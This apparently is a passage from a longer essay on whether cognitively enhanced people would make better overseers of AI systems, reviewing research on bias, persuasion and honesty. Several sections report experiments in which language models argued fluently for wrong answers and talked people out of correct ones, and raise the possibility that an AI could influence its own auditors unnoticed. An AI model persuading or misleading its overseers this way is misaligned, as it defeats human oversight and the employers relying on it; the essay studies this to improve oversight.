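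Cassario and colleagues suggest that able people have a clearer idea of which groups are their political allies and opponents. Disliking a group is different from misjudging evidence about it, so the surveys don't show that able people would be worse overseers. But they suggest a problem with anonymous review, in which overseers judge a system without knowing who made it. A more intelligent overseer might recognise a company's model from its style and mistakes when an ordinary overseer would not, and so be able to favour it.

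### The bias blind spot

People generally think they are less biased than others, a tendency known as the bias blind spot. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested whether intelligence reduces it. They described several well-known errors of judgement to university students, who then rated how prone they and other people were to each one. The students rated others as more prone than themselves to most of the errors. The more intelligent students showed this blind spot at least as much as the rest, and perhaps slightly more.

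An able student who claims to be less biased than average may be right, at least about errors that ability helps people avoid. The more damaging finding is that students without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors, so admitting that one might be biased seems to be a different skill from judging without bias.

Both findings make it less likely that enhanced people would notice their own rationalisations. So if a company asks its reviewers whether they can judge its model fairly, the most intelligent may be the most confident that they can, but their confidence is almost no evidence that they are right.

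### What bias costs an enhanced overseer

Signal detection theory can show how much bias would cancel the benefit of greater ability. Take an ordinary overseer with a sensitivity of 2 and an enhanced one with a sensitivity of 3. If both are unbiased and set their thresholds halfway between the average sound output and the average flawed one, the enhanced overseer does better in every way. Now suppose that each of them favours the system under review, so that they demand one standard deviation more evidence before objecting:

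| Overseer | Flawed outputs flagged, of 100 | Sound outputs flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unbiased | 84 | 16 |
| Ordinary, biased | 50 | 2 |
| Enhanced, unbiased | 93 | 7 |
| Enhanced, biased | 69 | 1 |

The biased enhanced overseer's threshold is 2.5 standard deviations above the average sound output and 0.5 below the average flawed one. About 69% of a bell curve lies above a point half a standard deviation below its average, so this overseer catches 69% of flaws, while the unbiased ordinary overseer catches 84%. But if half the outputs are flawed, both overseers judge about 84% of all outputs correctly.

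A bias this large is plausible, since the average gap between thresholds in Hubeny and colleagues' vaccine study was 0.90. A shift of 0.5, a little over half that gap, would cancel the enhanced overseer's advantage in catching flaws. Both overseers would then catch 84% of flaws, though the enhanced one would raise only 2 false alarms per 100 sound outputs, compared with 16 for the ordinary one.

Whether the biased enhanced overseer is worse overall depends on how harmful a missed flaw is compared with a false alarm. Suppose again that 10 outputs in 1,000 are flawed. The unbiased ordinary overseer catches about 1.5 more flaws than the biased enhanced one, but raises about 150 more false alarms. The ordinary overseer is therefore the better choice only if a missed flaw is at least 100 times as harmful as a false alarm. The ratio would be lower than that for most routine code, but it could be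 far higher for a decision to release a dangerous model.

Enhancement is still an improvement if it leaves bias unchanged, because the biased enhanced overseer catches 69 flaws while an equally biased ordinary one catches 50. An organisation does worse with the enhanced overseer only if that person is more biased than the alternative. This could happen if Kahan were right, but a more likely reason is that the most able candidates already work for the company whose system needs checking, or own shares in it.

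An employer that knew the size of the bias could also correct for it by telling the overseer to object more readily. But it is hard to find out how large the bias is for a particular person and system.

### The motives of an AI overseer

For people who review AI systems, their employer is a more obvious source of bias than their political party, which few of them will have to defend. Reviewers inside a company may own its shares, be fond of their colleagues, and believe that the company's success is good for the world. Outside evaluators may need another contract from the company.

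Career incentives can bias a reviewer in either direction. A manager who has promised a release date has a reason to see a fault as minor, while a safety researcher may become well known by finding a dangerous one. The researcher would be too quick to call a fault dangerous, which would produce false alarms.

Researchers also become attached to their own theories. Someone who has spent five years on a method for making AI honest will not want to find that a model trained with it lies. This motive would matter most for the enhanced researchers Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, because they would be judging their own ideas.

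Kahan and colleagues' explanation of political bias only partly applies to AI overseers. They argue that an ordinary citizen isn't harmed by being wrong about gun control, because one person's opinion changes nothing, but may lose friends by disagreeing with them. They think such conditions are rare, and point out that Americans don't divide along party lines over whether antibiotics work. An overseer's verdict does have consequences, so the overseer has a much stronger reason to get it right.

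People have less reason to avoid a mistake if nobody will learn of it for years. A reviewer who wrongly passes a piece of code may hear about it the next day, when the program crashes. One who wrongly approves a plan for aligning a future system might never be blamed, but would please colleagues immediately. Studies of political reasoning are therefore a better guide to the second kind of decision, which is also the kind people most want enhanced overseers to make.

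There is some evidence about motives outside politics. Marin and colleagues cite a study by Klaczynski and Lavallee in which people with a greater need for cognition were less biased when they judged arguments about their own occupation. Tappin and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment in which the psychologist Ziva Kunda showed people research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee criticised the research more than others did, but still raised their estimates of their own risk. An overseer might likewise take a warning seriously in private while finding fault with it in the written review that the company would act on.

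Stolp and colleagues' results suggest that giving reviewers an independent employer wouldn't remove every source of bias. Political values, such as concern about climate change or immigration, explained about 44% of the variation in the direction of people's bias. Once the researchers accounted for values, party loyalty explained only 2% more. By analogy, a reviewer's convictions about AI might matter more than who pays their salary. The analogy is loose, since nobody's income depended on their answers, and people who care about the climate may know more facts that support their view.

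In the same study, people who leaned left on climate also tended to lean left on migration, but the strength of a person's bias on one topic correlated at only 0.10 with its strength on the other. The true correlation is probably higher, because ten claims per topic gave only a rough measure of bias. Even so, a candidate for overseer who judges political claims fairly might not judge an employer's AI model fairly.

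These studies are a reason to expect that a modest enhancement would change bias little. They are weak evidence about a large enhancement, because even a sample as big as Stagnaro and colleagues' would include only about three people with an IQ above 145.

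## Testing whether intelligence protects against persuasion

Overseers with no stake in a verdict can still be talked into the wrong one. A language model can defend its own work at length, answer objections and try a different argument, so an overseer who questions it also gives it a chance to persuade them. Research on whether intelligence protects people from persuasion usually starts from a model that the American psychologist William McGuire published in 1968.

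### McGuire's two-step model

McGuire split persuasion into two steps. A person must first take the message in, which means attending to it and understanding it, and must then yield to it. The chance that the message changes the person's mind is the product of the two:

$$P(\text{influence}) = P(\text{reception}) \times P(\text{yielding, once received})$$

Intelligence affects the two steps in opposite ways. More intelligent people are more likely to follow an argument, but also more likely to see what is wrong with it. Invented figures for three groups show what can happen when the argument is complex:

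| Intelligence | Takes the message in | Yields once it is in | Influenced by a complex message | Influenced by a simple message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 40% | 60% | 24% | 57% |
| Middle | 70% | 50% | 35% | 48% |
| Higher | 95% | 30% | 29% | 29% |

The complex message influences the middle group most, because the lower group mostly fails to follow it and the higher group sees its flaws. The last column shows a simple message, which 95% of every group is assumed to be able to follow. The groups then differ only in their chance of yielding, so influence falls steadily as intelligence rises.

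How complex an argument is depends on the listener. When a very capable AI system explains its research, an enhanced overseer who is far more intelligent than any colleague might still be in the position of the middle group, able to follow the argument but not to find the flaw. A less able colleague would not understand the argument and so, on McGuire's model, would not be persuaded by it.

But failing to follow an argument is poor protection for an overseer, who has to give a verdict anyway. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) argue in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* that people who know little about a subject can't easily judge whether an argument is valid. They rely on rules of thumb, such as how expert the speaker seems, and may accept a conclusion without taking in the reasons. An overseer who couldn't follow an AI's argument might therefore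 approve the work because the argument looked rigorous, so the 24% in the table is probably too low for AI oversight.

In 1992 Wendy Wood and Nancy Rhodes published a meta-analysis of experiments on how easily people are influenced. People with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than people with low or high self-esteem, a pattern that McGuire's model allows. The pattern for intelligence was simpler, with less intelligent people being easier to influence than more intelligent ones.

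This is the best direct evidence that intelligence protects people, and it fits the last column of the table. Laboratory messages have to be short and clear enough for ordinary volunteers, so most participants could probably understand them. The result is weaker evidence about arguments that even the most able listeners struggle to follow. The experiments also took place decades before people could converse with persuasive machines.

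### An adviser that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how well people cope with such an assistant over several conversations. People first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. One question was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth made to the same size would be smoother. The questions were hard, and people got about half right.

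Each person then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the person's group, it argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, none of them or, in some experiments, two. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the person.

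The third experiment was the hardest test for the AI. The fifth question was the one that the person had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI argued for the wrong answer. Some people had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation, while others had received no feedback. The AI talked this many people out of their correct answer:

| The AI's record in the first four conversations | Without feedback | With feedback |
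|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 48% | 21% |
| Always right | 38% | 67% |

People who got no feedback relied at least as much on an AI that had been wrong four times as on one that had been right four times. The 10-point difference in reliance could be due to chance. The second experiment gave no feedback and ended on a question people felt unsure about. The AI changed the minds of about nine in ten people, regardless of its record.

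With feedback, people learned which adviser to trust. But the 67% in the table are people who trusted an AI with a perfect record and were misled the first time it was wrong. Their trust was reasonable, but it made them easier to mislead than people who had received no feedback. An overseer who has checked a model's routine work for months and found no problems is in a similar position when the model makes its first serious mistake.

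The argument influenced people as well as the track record. Another group in the same experiment saw only a one-line hint naming the wrong answer, with no reasons or chance to discuss it. Without feedback, the hint persuaded 16% of those who had received wrong hints before and 19% of those who had received right ones. The conversations were two to three times as persuasive, so people weren't simply deferring to a computer.

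People sometimes distrusted the adviser and followed it anyway. In the first experiment, where people received feedback, they rated the AI that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them adopted its answer to the last question. They also couldn't tell whether its errors were accidents or the result of instructions to mislead them. An overseer needs to know the difference, because a model that deceives people may need to be stopped rather than corrected.

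### Effort, expertise and education

Jones and colleagues measured need for cognition with a questionnaire in their first three experiments. This was their closest measure to intelligence, since they didn't give anyone an IQ test. The AI's chance of persuading someone fell by 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation higher they scored. Someone two standard deviations above average, in roughly the top 2%, would be about 8 percentage points less likely to be persuaded than average.

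The effect is small compared with that of feedback, which cut the always-wrong AI's influence by 27 points. It is also uncertain, because need for cognition was one of ten traits on the questionnaire, and its link with persuasion narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing that many. Its link with how far people's confidence moved was still significant after the correction.

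The 3.9 points are also an average over right and wrong arguments. People who enjoy thinking might be better at spotting bad arguments or more reluctant to give up an answer they have worked out, and the average doesn't show which. The same problem arose with Shaw and Nave's finding that people with higher fluid intelligence followed a faulty assistant less.

People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability got more of the original questions right and were more confident, but they were no harder to persuade, and in probability they were slightly easier to persuade. Jones and colleagues suggest that willingness to think carefully about an argument may matter more than expertise.

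However, the sample was poorly suited to testing expertise. The first three experiments used 671 psychology undergraduates at one American university, averaging about 21 years old, and the fourth used American adults recruited online. Only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so the experiments mostly compared people who knew little with people who knew slightly more. Nobody earned anything for being right, and some may have given in because the answer didn't matter to them.

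In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested people with a wider range of expertise and got a different result. They asked 240 Americans who had invested in shares to rank three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments. Each person discussed the ranking with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned to it, and then ranked the companies again. Of the 240 people, 47% changed their ranking. The 152 who called themselves beginners or intermediates seemed more susceptible to persuasion than the 88 who called themselves advanced or expert.

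That comparison was exploratory, and the task had no right answer. The researchers chose companies that a sensible investor could rank in any order, so beginners who moved towards the AI's ranking hadn't made a mistake. They may also have had good reason to think the AI knew more than they did. The two studies are compatible if expertise protects people only once they have a lot of it, but neither study was designed to test that.

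In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to an ordinary AI adviser or to one secretly designed to steer them towards a worse choice. More educated people were not clearly better at resisting, but a trial of that size could easily miss a modest benefit.

The older experiments suggest that intelligence protects people from being persuaded by simple messages. The newer ones measure only traits loosely related to intelligence, and their results are mixed. Nobody seems to have given people an IQ test and then had an AI argue with them over several conversations about questions with known answers. That study would be inexpensive, since the questions, the instructions to the AI and the scoring already exist.

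### When yielding is correct

AI systems are often right when people disagree with them, so an overseer has to accept sound arguments and reject unsound ones. An overseer who never changed their mind would be impossible to persuade but useless at the job. Resistance to persuasion is therefore best measured as sensitivity, by comparing how often a person yields to right answers with how often they yield to wrong ones.

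The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues allows a rough calculation. The adviser was either a language model or another participant, and on the last question it argued for the right answer about half the time:

| Adviser | Yielded when the adviser was right | Yielded when the adviser was wrong | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 65% | 33% | 0.8 |
| Language model | 78% | 63% | 0.4 |

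People gave way to the language model more often than to the human advisers in both cases, and they seemed only about half as sensitive to whether it was right. The difference in sensitivity could be due to chance, but it may also arise because people find it hard to argue well for something they believe is false, while the language model argued fluently for either side. The human advisers did worst when they had to defend a wrong answer they had rejected at the start, succeeding only 26% of the time.

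Sensitivity rose sharply with confidence. Jones and colleagues pooled conversations with AI from all four experiments, leaving out those in which the AI's record could have affected the result. Among people who were 50% confident in their original answer, right and wrong arguments worked about equally well. Among people who were 90% confident, right arguments succeeded about 17 points more often than wrong ones.

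This happened because confidence made people harder to persuade mainly when they were right. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's estimated chance of talking someone out of a correct answer fell from 82% to 60%, while its chance of talking someone out of a wrong answer fell only from 83% to 77%. Confident people were therefore harder to mislead but almost as easy to correct, as an overseer needs to be.

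The most promising way intelligence could help is by leading an overseer to work out more answers correctly and be sure of them for good reasons. A wrong argument would then more often contradict something the overseer already knew. Confidence without knowledge would not give the same protection. In these experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, although the researchers had deliberately picked misleading questions.

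The benefit would shrink where the capability gap is widest, because an overseer who can't do the task has no well-founded answer to defend. Across the pooled conversations, people yielded to 81% of right arguments and 71% of wrong ones. If the AI were right in 90 of every 100 disagreements, an overseer who yielded at those rates would accept 73 of its 90 right answers and reject about 3 of its 10 wrong ones, giving 76 correct verdicts. An overseer who always yielded would reach 90 correct verdicts.

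Yielding is then rational for someone who wants to be right as often as possible, and a more intelligent overseer might realize this sooner. But an overseer who always yields catches none of the AI's 10 errors, and the employer is paying for someone to catch them. If one of the 10 could cause a disaster, the 17 unnecessary rejections may be worth accepting.

### How persuasive AI has become

The strength of the persuader matters as much as the strength of the target. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with the best human persuaders they could find. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI who argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Compared with that group,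 agreement rose by this many points:

| Persuader | Rise in agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers who canvass the public | 6.9 |
| The best tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them were then coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They improved slightly, but the gain could have been due to chance. None of the 275 people Hackenburg and colleagues tested in these debates had an estimated persuasive effect as large as the AI's average.

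The AI also did better when money was at stake. In another experiment, people talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children, and could then give some of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

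Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

The AI was more persuasive than human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the policy and by 5.4 points among those who knew relatively more. The smaller lead suggests that knowledge of the issue protects people a little, but the evidence is only indirect because these figures don't measure how much the AI changed anyone's views.

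Forming a political opinion differs from judging an AI system. The members of the public had no duty to check anything, and there was no correct level of agreement. An overseer with a week to read a log file is better protected against persuasion than someone in a 14-minute chat. But the finding about false claims should worry anyone who expects overseers to notice falsehoods during a conversation.

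### Whether a cleverer target could keep up

Suppose that enhancement made an overseer 10 percentage points less likely to give up a correct verdict, and that each new generation of AI made the same overseer 4 points more likely to do so. The third new generation would cancel the benefit. If a new generation arrived every six months, this would take a year and a half, and the overseer couldn't be enhanced again on the same schedule.

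AI may not become more persuasive as it becomes more capable, contrary to the assumption in this example. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises an earlier large experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which a model's persuasiveness depended more on how rich its replies were in facts than on its size. If persuasion depends mainly on supplying plenty of relevant facts, today's models may already supply nearly as many as a listener can absorb. Similarly, more capable debaters were no harder to judge in the debates run by Engels and colleagues.

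However, GPT-4.5, the older model that Jones and colleagues used, sometimes admitted that the answer it was defending was wrong. It did so in 4.6% of the conversations where it defended a wrong answer to the questions that the researchers later reused. GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, never did so in 702 conversations. When a model did back down, it almost always failed to persuade. Overseers who press an AI about an error may therefore expose it less often with newer models, even if the models' arguments are no better.

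Overseers are also limited by how fast they can check claims. The AI made 37 claims in about 14 minutes, or roughly one every 23 seconds. If an overseer needed two minutes to check each one, checking them all would take 74 minutes. An enhanced overseer who worked twice as fast would still need 37 minutes. An employer could save more time by limiting the AI to a dozen claims, which an ordinary overseer could check in 24 minutes.

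In most of these experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade people. A deployed AI system may not have that aim, but it could still have learned to persuade people in training, as Wen and colleagues' model did. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that an AI with aims its developers didn't intend could influence the people who audit it.

Those people might not realise it was happening. When the AI in the investment study tailored its arguments to a person's circumstances, 59% of people changed their rankings, compared with 35% when it didn't. They noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but Rahman and colleagues found no detectable change in how correct or trustworthy they thought the AI was. An employer who asked overseers whether they trusted a model would have missed the effect.

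Most of the influence fades with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This would help an overseer who could return to a decision after a few months away from the model, but not one who had to approve a release on the day of the conversation or who talked to the same model every working day.

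Employers would probably give enhanced overseers the questions that nobody else could answer. The overseers would often be unsure of their own answers, and might wait years to learn whether the AI had been right. Ordinary students who felt unsure and received no feedback gave in about 89% of the time. Greater intelligence would have to make up for the uncertainty and delayed feedback as well as the persuader's skill. Training people to resist persuasion, or giving them faster feedback, might help without enhancement.

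## Testing whether intelligence makes people more honest and ethical

An overseer who understands a system perfectly and can't be manipulated may still wrongly approve it for personal gain, so ethical reliability has to be considered separately from good judgement. Researchers have looked for a link between intelligence and ethical conduct in cheating experiments, records of misconduct and crime, and games where people can cooperate or exploit each other.

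### Cheating when nobody can tell

Several studies of intelligence and honesty use private die rolls, as Kappes and colleagues did when they tested methylphenidate. In a common version, people earn more for reporting a higher number. Honest reports would average about 3.5, so a higher average indicates that some people in the group lied. Because nobody can tell which individuals lied, skill at avoiding detection affects these results less than it affects most evidence about misconduct.

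Ruffle and Tobol (2016), in *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth*, gave this test to 427 Israeli soldiers, who earned half an hour's early leave for each point they reported. The researchers compared the reports with each soldier's entrance score, which the army uses to assign recruits to jobs. Soldiers who scored too low to qualify for officer training reported 4.21 on average, claiming about 21 minutes more than they were due. Those who qualified averaged 3.5, the average honest reporting would produce.

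The entrance score is a poor measure of intelligence, because it also reflects schooling and, for men, an interview designed partly to judge honesty. Soldiers who hoped to become officers also had a reputation to protect. Ruffle and Tobol therefore repeated the experiment with 156 civilians in a Jerusalem shopping mall, who were rolling for cash. These people also took a short intelligence test that involved completing visual patterns:

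| Score on the pattern test, of 12 | Reported 1, 2 or 3 | Reported 4 or 5 | Reported 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | 10% | 42% | 48% |
| 10 | 22% | 57% | 21% |
| 11 or 12 | about 40% | about 50% | about 11% |
| Expected from honest people | 50% | 33% | 17% |

The lowest scorers reported an average of roughly 5.0 and the highest about 3.7, so the more able people lied much less. But they seem to have lied less obviously, reporting suspiciously few sixes and too many fours and fives, as if they wanted a little extra money without looking like cheats. An overseer with the same habit might never approve a disastrous system but might regularly describe a serious flaw as moderate.

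The result was similar for cognitive reflection, measured with three trick problems. Of the people who solved none, 41.5% reported a six, compared with 7.7% of those who solved all three. How honest people considered themselves did not predict what they reported.

Ruffle and Tobol cite two experiments that found otherwise. In one, by Gino and Ariely, neither cognitive reflection nor vocabulary was significantly related to cheating. In the other, by Fosgaard and colleagues, people with higher cognitive reflection were more likely to cheat. As its title indicates, *More intelligent extraverts are more likely to deceive* also links higher intelligence to dishonesty, among outgoing people. One suggested explanation is that people choose whichever response takes the least effort, and more intelligent people find lying easier.

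Whether more intelligent people lie more may depend on who benefits. *Understanding the Link between Intelligence and Lying* (2021) found that people who scored high on an intelligence test reported their die rolls honestly when they would keep the money themselves, but not when it went to charity. The published version (Drouvelis and Pearce, 2023) used a second cheating task as well as the die, and reported only "limited evidence" that more intelligent people lied more for a charity. Drouvelis and Pearce suggest that people want to think well of themselves, which is easier when they lie for a good cause. If the effect is real, an overseer who believes that their company's success will benefit humanity might refuse a bribe but still hide a flaw to keep a more reckless competitor from getting ahead.

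### Misconduct at school and work

Dice experiments involve small sums and a single decision. Records of real misconduct cover larger temptations and longer periods, but they include only misconduct that someone noticed or admitted.

*Individual differences and counterproductive academic behaviors in high school* summarises two meta-analyses of students. Paulhus and Dubois found a correlation of −0.21 between intelligence and dishonest behaviour. Cuadrado and colleagues found −0.19 for a broader range of misconduct, including cheating and plagiarism, and −0.22 among high-school students. These correlations are much weaker than the −0.50 to −0.60 that Hartshorne and May estimated in 1928, after observing and questioning more than 10,000 children.

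Able students may cheat less because they can get good marks without cheating. An able overseer also has less reason to fake an analysis that she can easily do properly. But being good at the work doesn't make a bonus for approving a system less tempting, so part of the effect seen in students probably wouldn't carry over to that case.

The evidence from workplaces is less encouraging. In 2014 Erik Gonzalez-Mulé, Michael Mount and In-Sue Oh pooled 35 samples of employees and found almost no correlation (−0.02) between mental ability and misconduct such as theft or deliberately poor work, though the result depended on who reported the misconduct. More able employees tended to help colleagues and the organisation more (a correlation of 0.23). So intelligence may make an overseer more useful to an employer without making her less likely to abuse her position.

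### Crime and the problem of detection

People with lower measured intelligence are more likely to have been convicted of a crime. The largest studies come from Scandinavia, where researchers can link the intelligence tests that young men took for military service to national crime registers. In 2012 Thomas Frisell, Yudi Pawitan and Niklas Långström did this for about 700,000 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. Men with higher scores were less likely to have been convicted of a violent crime, and adjusting for their parents' income and education barely changed the result.

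Families differ in ways that income and education don't capture, so the researchers also compared brothers. Between full brothers, who usually share a home, the link was about half as strong. Much of the link among unrelated people therefore came from something in their families or neighbourhoods rather than from intelligence itself. Even the remaining half may not be a direct effect, because a brother who does badly at school may struggle to find work or fall in with different friends, and raising his intelligence as an adult wouldn't change that history.

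Violence is also a poor guide to how an overseer might misbehave, because an overseer is more likely to mislead an employer or the public than to attack anyone. Fraud would be a better comparison, but only people in positions of trust can commit most kinds of fraud, and intelligent people get more of those positions. Counting convictions could therefore make intelligent people look more dishonest merely because they had more opportunities.

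Undetected wrongdoing distorts the figures in the other direction, making clever people look more honest than they are. Suppose that 10% of people commit fraud regardless of intelligence, and that investigators catch half of the ordinary offenders but only a fifth of the clever ones. The records would then show fraud by 5% of ordinary people and 2% of clever people.

There is some evidence that more intelligent people are slightly better at lying. Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues (2023), in *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?*, had Polish adults argue for and against their real opinions on topics such as vaccination and abortion. Each person gave one true and one false statement aloud, without preparation, and one of each in writing. Other people then read the written statements or transcripts of the spoken ones and judged which were sincere. They believed the spoken lies of more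 intelligent people more often, but intelligence explained only about 3% of the variation.

Intelligence had no clear effect on how convincing people's written lies were, when they had time to prepare. Judges recognised only half of these lies, no better than guessing. An employer would therefore have trouble spotting a lie from the wording of an overseer's written report, however intelligent the overseer was. An enhanced overseer might have more of an advantage when answering unexpected questions in an interview. The lies tested were about opinions, though, whereas an investigator can check an overseer's report against the system's records.

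### Cooperation and self-interest

Games played for money let researchers observe every betrayal. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, paid each player 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12. A player therefore earned more in any single round by defecting, whatever the other player did, but two players who kept cooperating earned more than two who kept defecting.

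The researchers gave British university students an intelligence test and later grouped them by score, without telling them how the groups were formed. Within each group, students played a repeated game in pairs, choosing each round whether to cooperate or defect. After each round, a pair had a 75% chance of playing another. The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally at first, but by the end the higher-scoring group was cooperating 80–90% of the time and the lower-scoring group about 40%. Lower scorers were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points but lost them their partner's trust.

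The gap in cooperation largely disappeared when the chance of another round fell to 50%, and both groups then cooperated little in all but one unusual session. This suggests that the gap didn't arise because intelligent people are nicer. Proto and colleagues concluded that intelligent people do not cooperate unconditionally. The two groups were also about equally likely to say they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel good.

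The payoffs may explain why cooperation was less attractive in the shorter game. With a 75% chance of continuing, a pair plays four rounds on average. Two steady cooperators each expect 4 × 48 = 192 points, while someone who defects at once and provokes lasting retaliation expects 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. With a 50% chance, the average is two rounds, and the figures are 96 and 75. The gain from lasting cooperation falls from 67 points to 21. But opening with cooperation against someone who always defects loses 13 points (25 − 12) in both games, so trusting a stranger in the shorter game risks the same loss for a smaller gain.

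An overseer who expects a long career can similarly gain from a reputation for honesty. But she may deal most often with the developers whose work she reviews. If they return favours over many years, foresight could help her maintain a dishonest arrangement as well as an honest one. She would give the developers their approvals in return for good references, leaving other people exposed to harm the system might cause.

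Foresight doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Proto and colleagues describe an earlier game by Burks and colleagues in which one player could send money to another, who could then return some of it. They played only once, so the second player had nothing to gain by returning money. More intelligent people still returned more to partners who had been generous, and less to those who hadn't. This looks like a preference for fairness, though it depends on how the other person behaves.

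The more intelligent players in Proto and colleagues' experiment didn't exploit the others, either. In mixed groups, cooperation rose over time among both higher and lower scorers, and their earnings converged. In a newer paper, *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that telling players each other's scores reduced cooperation, because more intelligent players had less trust in lower-scoring partners. Members of a review team would probably know which of them had been enhanced, so the same mistrust could arise.

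### Knowing what is right and doing it

Intelligence might improve conduct by helping people reason about what they ought to do. If so, people who reason about ethics for a living should behave better than equally educated people who don't. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this by comparing ethics professors with other philosophers and with professors in other fields. Most of these professors are presumably very intelligent, so the comparison tests the effect of moral reasoning rather than intelligence.

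*The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) lists 18 measures of ethicists' behavior, many of which don't depend on what people say about themselves. These include overdue library books, voting records, rubbish left behind at conferences, and replies to emails that seemed to come from students. Ethicists answered 62% of the emails, compared with 59% for other philosophers and 58% for professors in other fields, a difference that could be due to chance. About three quarters of speakers had paid their conference fees, both in ethics sessions and in other sessions. Among books that were off the shelf, 8.5% of those on ethics were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of other philosophy books.

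When Schwitzgebel and Rust pooled 17 of the measures, ethicists had behaved badly in 20.8% of cases and other philosophers in 21.1%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. However, the pool mixed very different kinds of conduct, and people disagree about whether some of them, such as eating meat, are wrong.

Eating meat also showed the clearest gap between opinion and conduct. In a survey of 573 professors, 60% of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of the rest. Ethicists generally held stricter views than the others but didn't live up to them more consistently.

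Other researchers replicated the main result in a survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists there behaved no better on most issues, though they ate less meat. They didn't hold consistently stricter views, so that part of the American result may not generalize.

None of these measures tested whether people would give up a large reward to fulfil a serious duty, and someone who forgets to return a library book might still refuse to endanger lives. But the results count against the idea that an overseer who reasons better about ethics will automatically act better. Training in ethics might help her recognise that approving a system would be wrong when she would otherwise have missed it.

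### Persson and Savulescu's warning

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that this gap between ability and morality makes cognitive enhancement dangerous. They claim that causing great harm is easier than doing equally great good. Scientific progress gives more people the means of mass killing, and cognitive enhancement would speed up that progress. Even if very few people want to use such means, a huge population will include some who do. Making people sufficiently more moral would remove this danger, but nobody knows how to do it yet. They conclude that cognitive enhancement is "in one respect for the worse" until somebody finds a way.

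Suppose that one person in 10 million would cause a catastrophe if able to. If a million people have the means, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 10%. If better science gives the means to 100 million people, a catastrophe is almost certain, even though nobody has become less moral.

The bioethicist John Harris disputed the first step. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he gives the example of Jasper Schuringa, an airline passenger who needed only a few minutes to help save 290 people from a man trying to blow up their plane. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, answer that chances to save many lives are rare because they arise only when lives are already in danger, whereas almost any driver could run into a crowd. They add that a person can be killed by removing just one of the many conditions life depends on, but keeping the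 person alive takes more than preserving one of them.

Harris also argues that moral enhancement must largely be cognitive enhancement. Racism, for example, rests partly on false beliefs, and education has done a great deal to reduce it. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon go further in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* and argue that the two can't be separated, because a person needs certain moral goods to flourish intellectually. If either argument is right, a well-designed enhancement would improve an overseer's morals along with her reasoning.

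Persson and Savulescu agree that better reasoning can correct false beliefs. But they think a person can know that racism is mistaken and still react with hostility to strangers, because being good also requires motives strong enough to overcome selfishness and prejudice. Harris himself concedes that people are bad at doing what they know they should. The evidence on ethics professors supports Persson and Savulescu on this point. The apparent effect of methylphenidate on cheating would also support them if other researchers can reproduce it, since the drug reduced lying without making people much more able.

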